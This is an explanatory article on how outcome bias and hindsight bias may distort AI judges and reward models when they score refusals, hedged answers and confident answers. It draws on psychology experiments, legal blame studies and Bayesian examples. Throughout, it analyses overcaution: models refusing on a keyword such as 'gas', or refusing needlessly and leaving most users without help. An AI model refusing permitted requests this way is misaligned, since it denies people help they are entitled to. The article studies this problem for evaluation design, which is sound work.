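# Outcome bias when AI judges evaluate refusals and hedged answers

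## What is outcome bias, and what counts as an outcome for an AI judge?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of its result, when the result gives no new information about how good the decision was. Psychologists first measured it in people. For example, when a patient dies on the operating table, observers think less of the surgeon's decision to operate than if the patient had lived, although the odds beforehand were the same in both cases. AI judges, which are language models that score, classify or compare other models' responses, can make the same error. Developers use their judgments to rank models on benchmarks (standard tests) and to train new ones. A judge that marks down cautious answers for a bad reason can therefore make the next model less cautious, and the opposite error can make it refuse too much.

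Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, considers a user who asks which common household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. The user might be a parent about to stock a cupboard or someone who wants to hurt a neighbour. Suppose an AI judge has to rate responses from three models. The first model refuses, citing the risk of harm. The second replies that the main danger is probably bleach with ammonia or with acidic cleaners, and suggests checking the labels. The third names the same combinations without the "probably".

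A refusal is a response that declines the request. An ethical refusal cites harm or norms, while a technical refusal cites the model's own limits, such as being unable to open a file. An over-refusal declines a request that the model could have answered safely. An abstention declines because the model does not know the answer. A hedge is wording such as "probably" or "I think" that marks uncertainty in a response that still answers.

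A judge should consider a response sound if the information available at the time justified it, whatever happened afterward. To find such a response, Anthropic imagines 1,000 different users sending the same message. Most who ask about household gases are probably curious or worried about safety, the information is easy to find online, and the few with bad intentions gain little from it, so Anthropic thinks an answer is probably fine. A request for detailed step-by-step instructions calls for more hesitation, and for some tasks the stakes are so high that the model should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse its help. The same standard applies when users lie. A model cannot check whether someone who asks about maximum medication doses is really a doctor, and the document says it behaves reasonably if it acts on a sensible reading of the information it has, even if that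 information later proves false. The document also warns against treating an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Suppose the judge learns that the person who received the confident answer used it to injure someone. This doesn't change the message the model saw or the 1,000 people who might have sent it, of whom, say, 2 mean harm. If the judge still estimates that 2 in 1,000 mean harm but lowers the score because this user was one of them, it shows outcome bias. If it raises its estimate to 100 in 1,000 and lowers the score because the model ignored what now seems an obvious danger, it shows hindsight bias, the tendency to think a result was more predictable than it was after learning it.

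*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) distinguishes two ways a result can affect a rating. In hindsight bias, the result changes the judge's estimate of how probable harm was, given everything the decision-maker could see, and the new estimate changes the rating. Outcome bias changes the rating without changing that estimate. Both can occur together, which distorts the rating more than either would alone.

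Baron and Hershey gave their participants the probabilities to isolate the direct route. In one case, a physician recommends a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Success would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision higher in the version where the operation succeeded than in the version where the man died. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication with 692 people, found the same effect.

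The classic source for hindsight bias is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. It found that people who learned how an event had ended judged that ending more likely than people who had not, and were largely unaware that knowing the ending had changed their judgment. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful replication and two failed ones in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Researchers have begun to test language models for the bias, for example in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026).

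The definition of outcome bias applies only when the result carries no new information about the decision. Baron and Hershey distinguished information held by the decision-maker alone, by the judge alone, and by both. In their surgery cases, the judge knew everything the physician knew, plus the outcome, so the outcome could not reveal anything about the quality of the choice. An AI judge often lacks information that the model had. If the model saw earlier messages that the judge did not, news of an injury may be fair evidence that the model missed a warning.

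### How AI judges and reward models work

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted to evaluate responses. According to *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), the prompt contains a task, the responses to evaluate, and a grading scheme called a rubric. In pointwise judging, the judge scores each response alone, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two responses, or declares a tie if the rubric allows it.

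The choice of format affects what a judge can compare a refusal with. The three responses to the chemicals question make three pairs, two of which include the refusal and an actual answer. A pairwise judge can then see what the user would have missed, but its verdict does not show whether either response was good. A pointwise judge sees only one response, so it needs a prior standard for what a refusal is worth. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of LLM judges, describes other drawbacks of both formats. The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of models, while single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. The study also found that GPT-4, then the strongest judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed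 with each other.

A reward model does a similar job during training. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) describes it as typically a language model modified to output a single score for a response instead of text. The reward model scores responses written by the model being trained, and the training algorithm adjusts that model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

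Developers use scores from judges and reward models mainly to filter training data, set the training reward, and benchmark models. OpenAI's safety training for GPT-5 used them in all three ways. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge model that read the company's content policy and removed training examples with unsafe answers. Next, one reward model scored each response for safety and another for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward was the product of the two. In an invented example, a curt refusal that scored 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness would get a reward of 0.2, while a detailed answer that scored 0 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness would get 0. A refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives can get a higher reward than a curt one, because the helpfulness score also credits indirect help. Finally,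 a reasoning model graded the finished models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic.

Casu and colleagues point out that judges also label the data developers use to train new models, so a judge's systematic errors at any of these points may carry over into models that had no contact with that judge.

### Later events, correct answers and visible form

Most AI judges see only text, so a result can sway them only if the text contains it or they can work it out. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge answers to an elementary maths problem that it could solve on its own, the wrong answers in the text led it to a wrong verdict. In a typical grading prompt, three things can serve as the outcome, as the patient's death does in the surgery story: what happened after the response, whether the final answer is correct, and the visible form of the response.

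Events after the response are the kind of outcome closest to those in the psychologists' experiments. A judge that grades a response seconds after the model wrote it has no later events to look at. A judge can see them if the transcript continues, for example when the user writes back that the fumes made them ill, or when an AI agent runs a command and the log shows that it deleted the wrong folder. Judges that act as agents may see more of these events. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) contrasts judges that see only a transcript with judges that can use tools and gather their own evidence, and judges with tools can also find out what happened after the response.

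The correctness of the final answer is also an outcome, though a less obvious one. Suppose a model rightly puts the probability of a diagnosis at 60% and says it is "probably" the cause. In ten such cases, it will be right about six times. The reasoning is equally good in all ten, so a judge that praises it in the six correct cases and faults it in the other four is rewarding luck. Similarly, when a model declines to guess because it has no good basis for an answer, the abstention looks like a failure once the judge sees that the model's best guess would have matched the answer key.

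Lukassen and colleagues ran a closely related test, called fallacy oversight, from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases. Each item has two answers that reach the same correct result, one of them better explained. They then put a flaw in the better answer's reasoning. In one example, the flawed answer correctly concludes that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, but for the worthless reason that 3.8 has fewer digits. The judge should now switch to the other answer, and a judge that doesn't has probably looked at the result and skipped the argument. The items are maths and science questions with definite answers, and none involves a refusal, so applying the findings to refusals requires inference.

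Considering correctness is not a bias when the judge's task is to assess correctness. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt included a reference solution, it did so in only 3 of the 20. The reference solution made GPT-4 a better judge of maths answers, but it may distort the rating when a judge is supposed to assess how well a model handled its uncertainty, because the judge then knows the outcome.

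Visible form means whether the response refuses, hedges or sounds confident. A preference for one form is a bias towards surface form, not outcome bias in the psychologists' sense, because form is part of the response and exists before the response has any consequences. *BiasScope* (2026) describes one version, a tendency to favour answers that look more precise or detailed even when the precision is wrong. *Grounded but Not Immune* cites work in which judges penalised markers of uncertainty. In the chemicals case, the hedged and the confident answer name the same combinations. If the evidence supports both wordings equally well, a judge that prefers the confident one for its tone has made this kind of error, whether or not it knows what happened to the user.

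Outcome bias and surface-form bias are easy to confuse because they can have the same effect on scores. A judge may give a refusal full marks because it looks like the sort of response after which nothing bad happens. The judge hasn't seen a result, so it uses the response's form as a substitute. The two biases need different remedies. Hiding the result from a judge removes the source of outcome bias but doesn't affect surface-form bias, because the judge still has to read the response.

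A judge can also have good reason to consider a response's form. "Probably" is a claim about confidence that may be accurate or inaccurate, and a refusal leaves the user without an answer. The judge shows this bias only when it scores equally sound responses differently because of their form.

### Sound reasoning and good results

Decision analysts often use a two-by-two table to separate the quality of a decision from its result. *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026), a column in the American Statistical Association's magazine *Amstat News*, names each cell. The table below fills those cells with two responses to the chemicals question. Each row has one response, so only the user differs between the columns.

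| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | *Deserved win.* The model gives the hedged answer because most people who ask want to avoid the gas. The user moves the ammonia to another shelf. | *Bad beat.* The model gives the same hedged answer for the same reason. This user is one of the few who mean harm, and injures someone. |
| **Unsound reasoning** | *Dumb luck.* The model refuses because the question contains the word "gas". This user is one of the few who mean harm, and gives up. | *Just deserts.* The model gives the same refusal for the same reason. The user is a parent who later mixes two cleaners and falls ill. |

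In the two cells with a malicious user, the reasoned answer looks reckless and the keyword refusal looks wise. A judge that scored by results would therefore rank the two responses the wrong way round for this user. Refusals do not always belong in the bottom row. If the user had asked for step-by-step instructions, a model that considered who was likely to send that request and declined would have reasoned soundly, even if this user turned out to be a chemistry teacher.

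According to a column in Amstat News, people instinctively judge a decision by its outcome, while a decision analyst judges it by how well it was made. The column calls dumb luck, where a bad decision turns out well, the most damaging case, because the reward arrives before anyone notices the flaw and so teaches people to repeat the decision. Nearly the same thing happens when a language model is trained, since a high score makes the response that earned it more likely next time.

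How much of this a training method can catch depends on what it scores. Outcome-based supervision trains or grades a model on its final answer or results, while process-based supervision trains or grades it on the reasoning or steps that led to the answer. A developer who wants correct sums can reward correct sums without outcome bias. The bias arises when people read the score as a measure of how sound the response was. In the reinforcement stage that Yuan and colleagues describe, both reward models receive only the prompt and the final response. A model that refuses because of the word "gas" would therefore earn the same reward as one that refuses after weighing who might be asking, if the two refusals were worded identically.

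## How strongly do outcomes sway human professionals?

People rate a decision lower when it turns out badly, even if they know the odds. In the 2023 replication of Baron and Hershey's surgery case, the patient's death lowered ratings of the decision to operate by about one standard deviation. The most precise measurements come from students and members of the public. Studies of nurses, doctors, managers and coaches find effects in the same direction, but some cannot separate bias from reasonable guesses, based on the outcome, about facts the raters did not have.

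Psychologists usually express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

### How a known ending changes what seemed likely

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read the passage without an ending, and four other groups each read it with a different ending presented as true. Everyone then estimated how probable each of the four endings had been, given the facts in the passage. Among English-speaking students, those given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%.

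Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, the students who read an ending gave it a higher probability than the students who had not read it. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and it appeared whether the ending was true or invented. The ending also changed how relevant students found particular facts. For example, the Gurkha passage stated that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated this sentence's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1.

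Telling people to disregard the ending hardly helped. Another 80 students read an ending and had to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates still rose by an average of 9.2 points, not significantly less than in the first experiment. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed what other students who did not know the ending had answered, and knowing the ending raised their guesses by 8.7 points. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff describes the bias as a form of overconfidence, because people underestimate how much they still had to learn.

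Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues, in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), ran it with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect (d = 0.60). FORRT lists failed replications by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025), and Seda's team concluded that Fischhoff's experiment replicates poorly. These failures are a reason to be careful with the exact size of his effect, but the evidence for hindsight bias also includes newer experiments with different stories.

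### Ratings of decisions when the odds are known

In the first of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Each student rated both the successful and the failed version of a decision, spaced far apart in the list. The decision to perform a bypass operation averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Over all pairs, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time, lower 9% of the time and the same otherwise. Many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answers, so the design probably understated the effect.

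Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. One was unsure, and seven said no but still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, and all four showed the bias. A later experiment had 29 students rate decisions from −30 to 30 and counted ratings only from those who said that outcomes should not matter. Successful decisions still scored 2.9 points higher on average, a small gap on a 60-point scale.

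Some students defended counting the outcome. One wrote that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", which treats luck as a skill. Others followed the rule that bad results are a sign of bad decisions, which often works in ordinary life. Baron and Hershey suspect that people apply this rule out of habit, even in cases like those in their study, where the outcome is no evidence of how good the decision was.

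In their last experiment, the outcome led people to prefer the worse decision-maker. The 111 students imagined a partner who chooses between two decks of cards and wins $20 for each of them if the card is red. One deck is half red, and the mix in the other is unknown. In one version, the partner draws first from the unknown deck and then switches to the half-red one. Switching makes sense if the first card was black, but it is the weaker choice if the card was red, because that suggests the unknown deck has many red cards. Yet among the 29 students who read that the partner won twice, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose for them and 1 became less willing. Among the 29 who read that the partner lost twice, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

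*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* replicated the bypass experiment but showed each person only one version of the case. Before rating the decision, participants had to state correctly what share of patients die from the operation. On the original seven-point scale, the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death (d = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). Every version included an outcome, so the experiment cannot show whether success raises the rating, death lowers it, or both.

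The replication also complicates the original finding about whether people think outcomes should count. Only 44 participants said that the outcome should probably or definitely not count. They showed the bias as well (d = 0.64), although with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the others thought the outcome should count, with averages above 4 on a five-point scale. Participants answered this question just after rating the decision, so some may have been justifying their rating. Still, the replication doesn't support the assumption that people generally accept the decision analyst's standard but fail to meet it.

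### Doctors, nurses, managers and coaches

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) ran the medical experiment closest to judging AI responses. They had anaesthesiologists review cases in which the care was identical but the patient's injury was either temporary or permanent. The reviewers were less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent. They were specialists assessing work in their own field, as developers expect AI judges to do.

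Baron and Hershey discuss a 1981 study by Mitchell and Kalb that found a similar pattern among nurses. The nurses read about lapses by other nurses, such as leaving a bed rail down. In one version the patient fell out of bed, and in the other nothing happened. When the patient fell, the nurses judged that an accident had been more probable and that their colleague was more responsible. Baron and Hershey doubt that this is all bias. A fall may be evidence that the patient was restless or confused, which the colleague could have noticed even though the description didn't mention it. "Responsible" can also mean that someone should answer for the harm, regardless of how good the decision was.

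The same doubt applies to managers. Zakay (1984), also cited by Baron and Hershey, found that managers use good results as one criterion when they evaluate other managers' decisions. A manager who reviews a failed product launch rarely has a full record of what the team knew, so the failure is weak evidence about the quality of the team's decision.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* cites work by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), which found that basketball coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that gives almost no evidence of whether the strategy was good. It also cites research by König-Kersting and colleagues (2021), in which people's trust in financial agents depended on the outcomes of risky investments, even though chance alone determined those outcomes.

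One study cited in the same literature review suggests that seniority weakens outcome bias, while another suggests that the bias grows when people are thinking about their professional identity. If both findings hold up, expertise has no single effect, and calling a judge an expert doesn't guarantee that it will ignore outcomes.

Outcome bias is a particular concern in law because courts usually see a decision only after it has gone wrong. To decide whether someone was negligent, a court should ask how large the risk would have looked to a reasonable person at the time. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) compared judgments of a precaution made in foresight and in hindsight, and showed that people who see a harm as more probable after the fact also find the person who failed to prevent it more culpable. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, cite studies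 in France and Germany in which the severity of an outcome affected what legal experts thought a person had known or intended. They also cite work by Tobia (2020) as a possible exception.

### The same farmer with and without a flood

Kneer and Skoczeń studied how bad outcomes lead to blame in ten experiments with 2,043 participants, all recruited online in the United States. In their main story, a strawberry farmer named Ms. Russel houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. In previous years she took precautions, and no flood came. This year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In the neutral version, the river stays low. In the bad version, an unforeseen downpour floods the houses, and a worker and his two children die.

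In the first experiment, 169 people each read one version. They judged how likely a flood had objectively been and whether Ms. Russel had good reasons to believe there would be none. They then rated whether she had been aware of a substantial risk (recklessness), whether she should have been aware of one (negligence), and how much blame and punishment she deserved.

The flood raised all these ratings against her. The effect on the objective probability was d = 0.66, close to the 0.60 in the successful replication of Fischhoff. The effect was 0.61 for negligence, 0.70 for blame and 1.18 for punishment. Recklessness rose least (0.33), perhaps because the story makes it explicit that she expected no flood.

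Kneer and Skoczeń then analyzed how the ratings were related. The results suggest that after the flood, people think Ms. Russel had weaker reasons to feel safe, which leads them to think she should have seen the danger and therefore to blame her more. Once the analysis accounted for these two judgments, the flood had no significant further effect on blame, but about two-thirds of its effect on punishment remained. Hindsight bias therefore seems to explain most of the increase in blame, while the deaths themselves also affect punishment. However, participants always answered the probability questions first, which may have encouraged them to make their later ratings consistent with those answers.

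Other work supports the split between blame and punishment. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) traced the effect of outcomes on moral judgments to perceived negligence and probability. *They should have known better* reports two studies of a driver who causes an accident, in which the outcome had a fairly slight effect on blame and a substantial effect on punishment. Nobes and colleagues (2023) likewise found that people mostly assign heavy punishment only when the person was negligent and the result was bad. They also discuss whether such effects come from hindsight bias or from people sensibly updating their view of someone after learning what happened.

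To find out which it is, Kneer and Skoczeń showed 84 people both endings side by side, with a different farmer in each. If people believed that a flood is good evidence of negligence, they should have rated the two farmers differently. But more than 60% gave both farmers identical ratings on each question except punishment, where 49% did. Many of the differences in probability came from a slider that was hard to set precisely. Counting gaps of up to five points as matches, about 80% gave both farmers the same probability.

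Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that the effect on blame is a bias by people's own standards, because it arises when people judge one case alone and mostly disappears when they can see that only the ending differs. However, the side-by-side format may reveal what the experiment is about, and participants may level their ratings to look consistent. This can happen, as Baron and Hershey's students remembered and repeated their earlier ratings. But about half the participants still gave the two farmers different punishments, so the wish to look consistent can't have been overwhelming. Kneer and Skoczeń don't regard the remaining effect on punishment as a mistake, because punishment also serves purposes such as deterrence.

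They also tried three ways to reduce the effect in people who learned of only one actual ending. The table gives the size of the outcome effect (Cohen's d) in each version of the flood story.

| What participants saw | Objective probability | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| One ending, after first estimating the probability of a flood | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
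| Both possible endings, and which one happened | not significant | not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| One ending, and an expert's statement that the chance was 5% | not significant | not significant | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Two farmers side by side, one for each ending | not significant | small | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Asking for an estimate beforehand did not significantly reduce the effect on blame in an analysis that pooled this story with a second one, whereas the other methods in the table did. The expert's figure removed the effect on probability and negligence, but some extra blame remained. This resembles what Baron and Hershey found when they stated the odds. If people accepted the expert's number, different views of the risk can't explain the extra blame. But some evidently did not, since over half the participants gave an objective probability above 5%.

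The second story was about John, who tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection on a usually deserted highway. In one ending no other car is in sight, and in the other he hits a car and injures its driver. Most results were the same as for the first story. When people read only one ending, the effect of the outcome was 0.52 for blame and 1.45 for punishment. When they read both endings side by side, 86% blamed the drivers in the two endings equally. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) later tested language models on Kneer and Skoczeń's materials in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*.

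### Refusals as omissions

None of these experiments involved an AI system that refused a request, so applying them to refusals requires inference. The main complication is that a refusal is an omission, and any harm comes from the user lacking the help that the model withheld. When a model answers and the user misuses the answer, the model has contributed to the harm by acting.

People often judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency called omission bias (studied by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991). *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* cites research showing that people also feel more regret when action ends badly than when inaction does. An AI judge with the same tendency would be harder on an answer that led to an injury than on a refusal that led to an equally bad one. Doctors face a similar incentive when they practise defensive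 medicine, avoiding risky procedures or ordering extra tests mainly to protect themselves from blame. A needless refusal is like the avoided procedure, and a needless warning is like the extra test.

However, people do not always judge omissions leniently. Baron and Hershey described a woman with a 5% chance of a curable cancer. She and her physician had agreed to treat it immediately only if the probability reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also come back positive for 20% of healthy women. Of 1,000 such women, 50 have cancer and 40 of them test positive, as do 190 of the 950 who are healthy. A positive result therefore means a 17% chance of cancer (40 out of 230). Even that is below the 20% threshold, so the physician should skip the test, which has its own costs and risks.

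The students rated the physician who ordered the useless test higher than the one who rightly skipped it. On a scale from −30 to 30, the physician who ordered it averaged 16.8 if the woman turned out to be healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer, while the physician who skipped it averaged −1.0 and −9.3. In a later experiment with the same case, the ratings were 18.7 and 13.4 with the test, and −10.5 and −11.0 without it. Ordering the test affected the ratings far more than the outcome did, so physicians who test defensively would get better ratings from people like these students. The students may not have worked out that the test was useless, but if so, they relied on the belief that a careful doctor runs tests.

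The flood story also involves an omission, since Ms. Russel failed to install protection, while John's speeding is an action. The outcome affected blame at least as much in her case, with an effect of 0.70 in the first experiment and 0.94 when Kneer and Skoczeń ran the one-ending version again, against 0.52 for John. Her story involves three deaths and his an injury, so the difference can't be attributed to omission versus action alone. But her case does show that people will blame someone for inaction when they expect that person to act. Whether a judge penalizes a refusal may likewise depend on what it treats as the model's job. It will treat the refusal like the skipped test if that job is to help, and like the extra test if the job is to be cautious.

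Refusals are also harder to judge by outcome than answers, because the judge would have to know what the user would have done with an answer. Baron and Hershey used gambles to test the effect of such forgone outcomes, because in medicine people usually can't know how the rejected option would have turned out. In one case, a man took a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won. Across all such pairs, the forgone result moved ratings by 5.0 points on average, about half the 9.9 points for results that people experienced.

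Even this weaker influence can have little effect on how most refusals are judged, because the judge has little information about what happened afterwards. If someone uses an answer to hurt a neighbour, an incident report may lead back to the conversation, but if a model refuses to say which cleaners are dangerous together and a parent later mixes them, the conversation log probably ends at the refusal. A judge equally biased by both kinds of outcome would still mark down answers more often, because it would see more of the harm caused by answers than by refusals.

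## When is it reasonable to judge a response by its outcome?

A bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision, but only for a judge who does not already know how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who knows only that a space-shuttle accident happened can reasonably start from the hypothesis that people made bad decisions. Results are most useful as evidence when the decision-maker knew much more than the judge, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead the judge.

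Someone who thinks less of a decision after it fails is therefore not necessarily biased. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticized research on the subject for failing to establish a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that their criticism relies on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. The ordinary fallacy is to reason that bad decisions cause bad results, this result was bad, and so the decision was bad. In the probabilistic version, the conclusion is only that the decision was probably bad, or more likely to be bad than it seemed before, and whether that is a mistake depends on the probabilities involved.

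### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how far new evidence should change a probability. Suppose an AI judge reviews answers to questions about household chemicals but cannot see the earlier messages in each conversation. The numbers here are illustrative. The judge knows that 80% of such answers are sound, that a sound answer leads to harm 2% of the time, and that an unsound one does so 10% of the time. It then learns that a particular answer led to harm:

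P(sound | harm) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.016 / 0.036 ≈ 0.44

In a batch of 1,000 answers, 800 are sound and 200 are unsound. Of these, 16 sound answers and 20 unsound ones lead to harm. Sound answers therefore make up 16 of the 36 that lead to harm (about 44%), compared with 784 of the 964 that don't (about 81%).

Harm therefore lowers the probability that the answer was sound by 36 percentage points, while the absence of harm raises it by only about one. This is because harm is five times as likely after an unsound answer as after a sound one, but most unsound answers also end without harm. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. By this arithmetic, such a commission would learn little from the good result about whether the policy was sound.

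Lipshitz's objection does apply to a judge that calls an answer unsound just because it led to harm. That judge would be wrong about 16 of the 36 harmful answers, or 19 of 24 if 95% of all answers had been sound. Outcomes are also a poor way to sort the whole batch. A judge that called every harmful answer unsound and every harmless one sound would make 196 mistakes in 1,000 answers, against 200 for a judge that called every answer sound.

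An unbiased judge can still give lower scores after harm. Suppose it gives 10 points to a sound answer and 0 to an unsound one, and averages them by probability when unsure. If it accepts the probabilities above, it should give 8.0 before it knows the result, 4.4 after harm and 8.1 after no harm. A score of 2 after harm would be an overreaction.

The result has less effect as the judge learns more about the decision. In the table, the chances of harm stay the same and only what the judge knew beforehand changes.

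| What the judge knows before the result | Probability of soundness before | After harm | After no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often such answers are sound | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Also most of what the model saw | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Everything the model saw, and that the answer was sound | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything the model saw, and that the answer was unsound | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the result has no effect. When a judge can see that an answer was sound, it already knows that 2% of such answers lead to harm, and the injury shows only that this was one of them. Lowering the score because of the injury is outcome bias. A judge might do so because it doubts that it has seen everything, and Baron and Hershey suspect that some of their students had this doubt. They still count this as bias unless the judge has a good reason to disbelieve what it was told.

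The same rule applies to correctness. Suppose sound reasoning gives the right answer to an easy question 90% of the time and unsound reasoning does so 30% of the time. With the same 80% starting point, a right answer raises the probability that the reasoning was sound to 92%, and a wrong one lowers it to 36%. If sound reasoning is right 60% of the time on a hard diagnosis and a careless guess is right 50% of the time, a right answer raises the probability only to 83%, and a wrong one lowers it only to 76%. An answer key is therefore least informative about the quality of reasoning on uncertain questions, where a careful model should hedge or abstain.

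A judge can also learn about the odds from results, as with a draw from Baron and Hershey's unknown deck. If answers about household chemicals led to injury far more often than anyone expected, developers should revise their estimate of the risk and perhaps have the model answer differently. The earlier answers would still be sound, because the model gave them before that evidence existed.

### Moral luck and blame

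Some philosophers hold that a result can matter even when it carries no information about the decision. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams began the modern debate on this idea, called moral luck, in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two otherwise conscientious drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail, but only one driver has a child in his path. People tend to blame that driver more, although they also believe that blame should depend only on what a person controls. Nagel thought this conflict had no solution. Michael Moore, who accepts moral luck, argues that people feel more guilt and resentment after harm because whoever caused it really is more blameworthy. The opposing reply, called the epistemic argument, applies Baron and Hershey's point about hidden information to blame. Opponents argue that we rarely know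 exactly what someone intended or how careless they were, so we treat the result as a clue, and that we would stop doing so if we knew the two drivers were exactly alike.

Even if Moore is right about blame, grading a model's policy (its general way of responding to a kind of message) is a different question. Blame is about a past act and what the person responsible now deserves or owes. A grade used in training affects how the model responds to the next 1,000 people who ask, and one earlier user's bad luck makes no difference to them. A company might owe compensation to someone injured after a sound answer and still have no reason to make its model refuse the question in future.

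The philosopher David Enoch makes a similar distinction with a basketball coach who must choose a player for the last shot of a tied game. We can judge her choice by the probabilities she had, whether or not the shot goes in. Enoch argues that this judgment predicts her future decisions better than the result does. Williams denied that rationality is immune to luck. In his example, an artist leaves his family to pursue his art, and success can justify the choice afterward. But when he left, the artist could not have known that he would succeed. Baron and Hershey write that an outcome cannot by itself improve a decision unless the decision-maker is clairvoyant.

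### The unobserved result of a refusal

So far, the judge has known what happened, but after a refusal it usually cannot know what an answer would have led to. Statisticians have studied this difficulty in other settings as the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains it with bail decisions. A court can find out whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if it releases them. The recorded outcomes therefore come only from defendants the court chose to release, who are not a random sample of all defendants.

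D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem at a small-loan company that wanted to know whether an AI system could improve on its loan officers. The company could check repayment records when the AI would have rejected a loan that an officer had approved, but it had no records for loans that an officer had rejected and the AI would have approved. Neither work is about chatbots, but chatbot developers face much the same problem. They can look for harm after an answer that a stricter model would have refused, but when their model refuses a request that a more permissive model would have answered, they have no outcome to check.

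Without further assumptions, evaluators can only calculate a range for the difference in penalties between two models. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 requests, and a new version would answer 60 of those 100. Each harmful answer adds one penalty point, and so does each needless refusal. If all 60 answers would lead to harm, the new version gets 60 more penalty points than the old one on these requests. If none would, it gets 60 fewer, so the range is 120 points wide. In D'Amour's formula for a comparison with a single existing system, the width per case is (1 + c) × s, where s is the share of cases that the existing system rejects and the new one would accept, and c is the penalty for a needless rejection relative to that for a harmful acceptance. With c = 1 and s = 0.06, the width is 0.12 points per request.

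A judge that scores a single refusal lacks the same information and may imagine a result instead. It might picture the user who wanted to poison a neighbour and decide that the refusal prevented an injury, or picture the parent who went on to mix two cleaners and decide that it caused one, but neither imagined result is evidence. If 2 in 1,000 people who ask mean harm, as in the earlier example, refusing all of them obstructs at most 2 attackers and leaves 998 other people without an answer. A judge has to weigh both effects to grade the refusal soundly.

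Some researchers have built the assumption that favours the refuser into their methods. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that filled in a missing result as negative whenever several decision-makers consistently rejected a case. For refusals, the equivalent would be treating a request as dangerous because five models declined it. That is reasonable if the models assessed the danger independently, but not if they all made the same mistake, such as reacting to the word "gas".

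A judge of refusals has to imagine the result, and it is uncertain how strongly an imagined result would sway it. Baron and Hershey proposed that a known result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. A death during surgery, for example, would draw attention to the risk of operating. To test this, they told 41 students the result of each medical decision and asked them to rate the importance of the arguments for and against it. Students gave more weight to the arguments in favour after a success, but only when a physician had chosen whether to operate. The researchers found no significant shift when the patient chose or when the decision was about a diagnostic test. In their gambling experiment, the result of the rejected option affected ratings of the decision but did not significantly change the weight given to the arguments.

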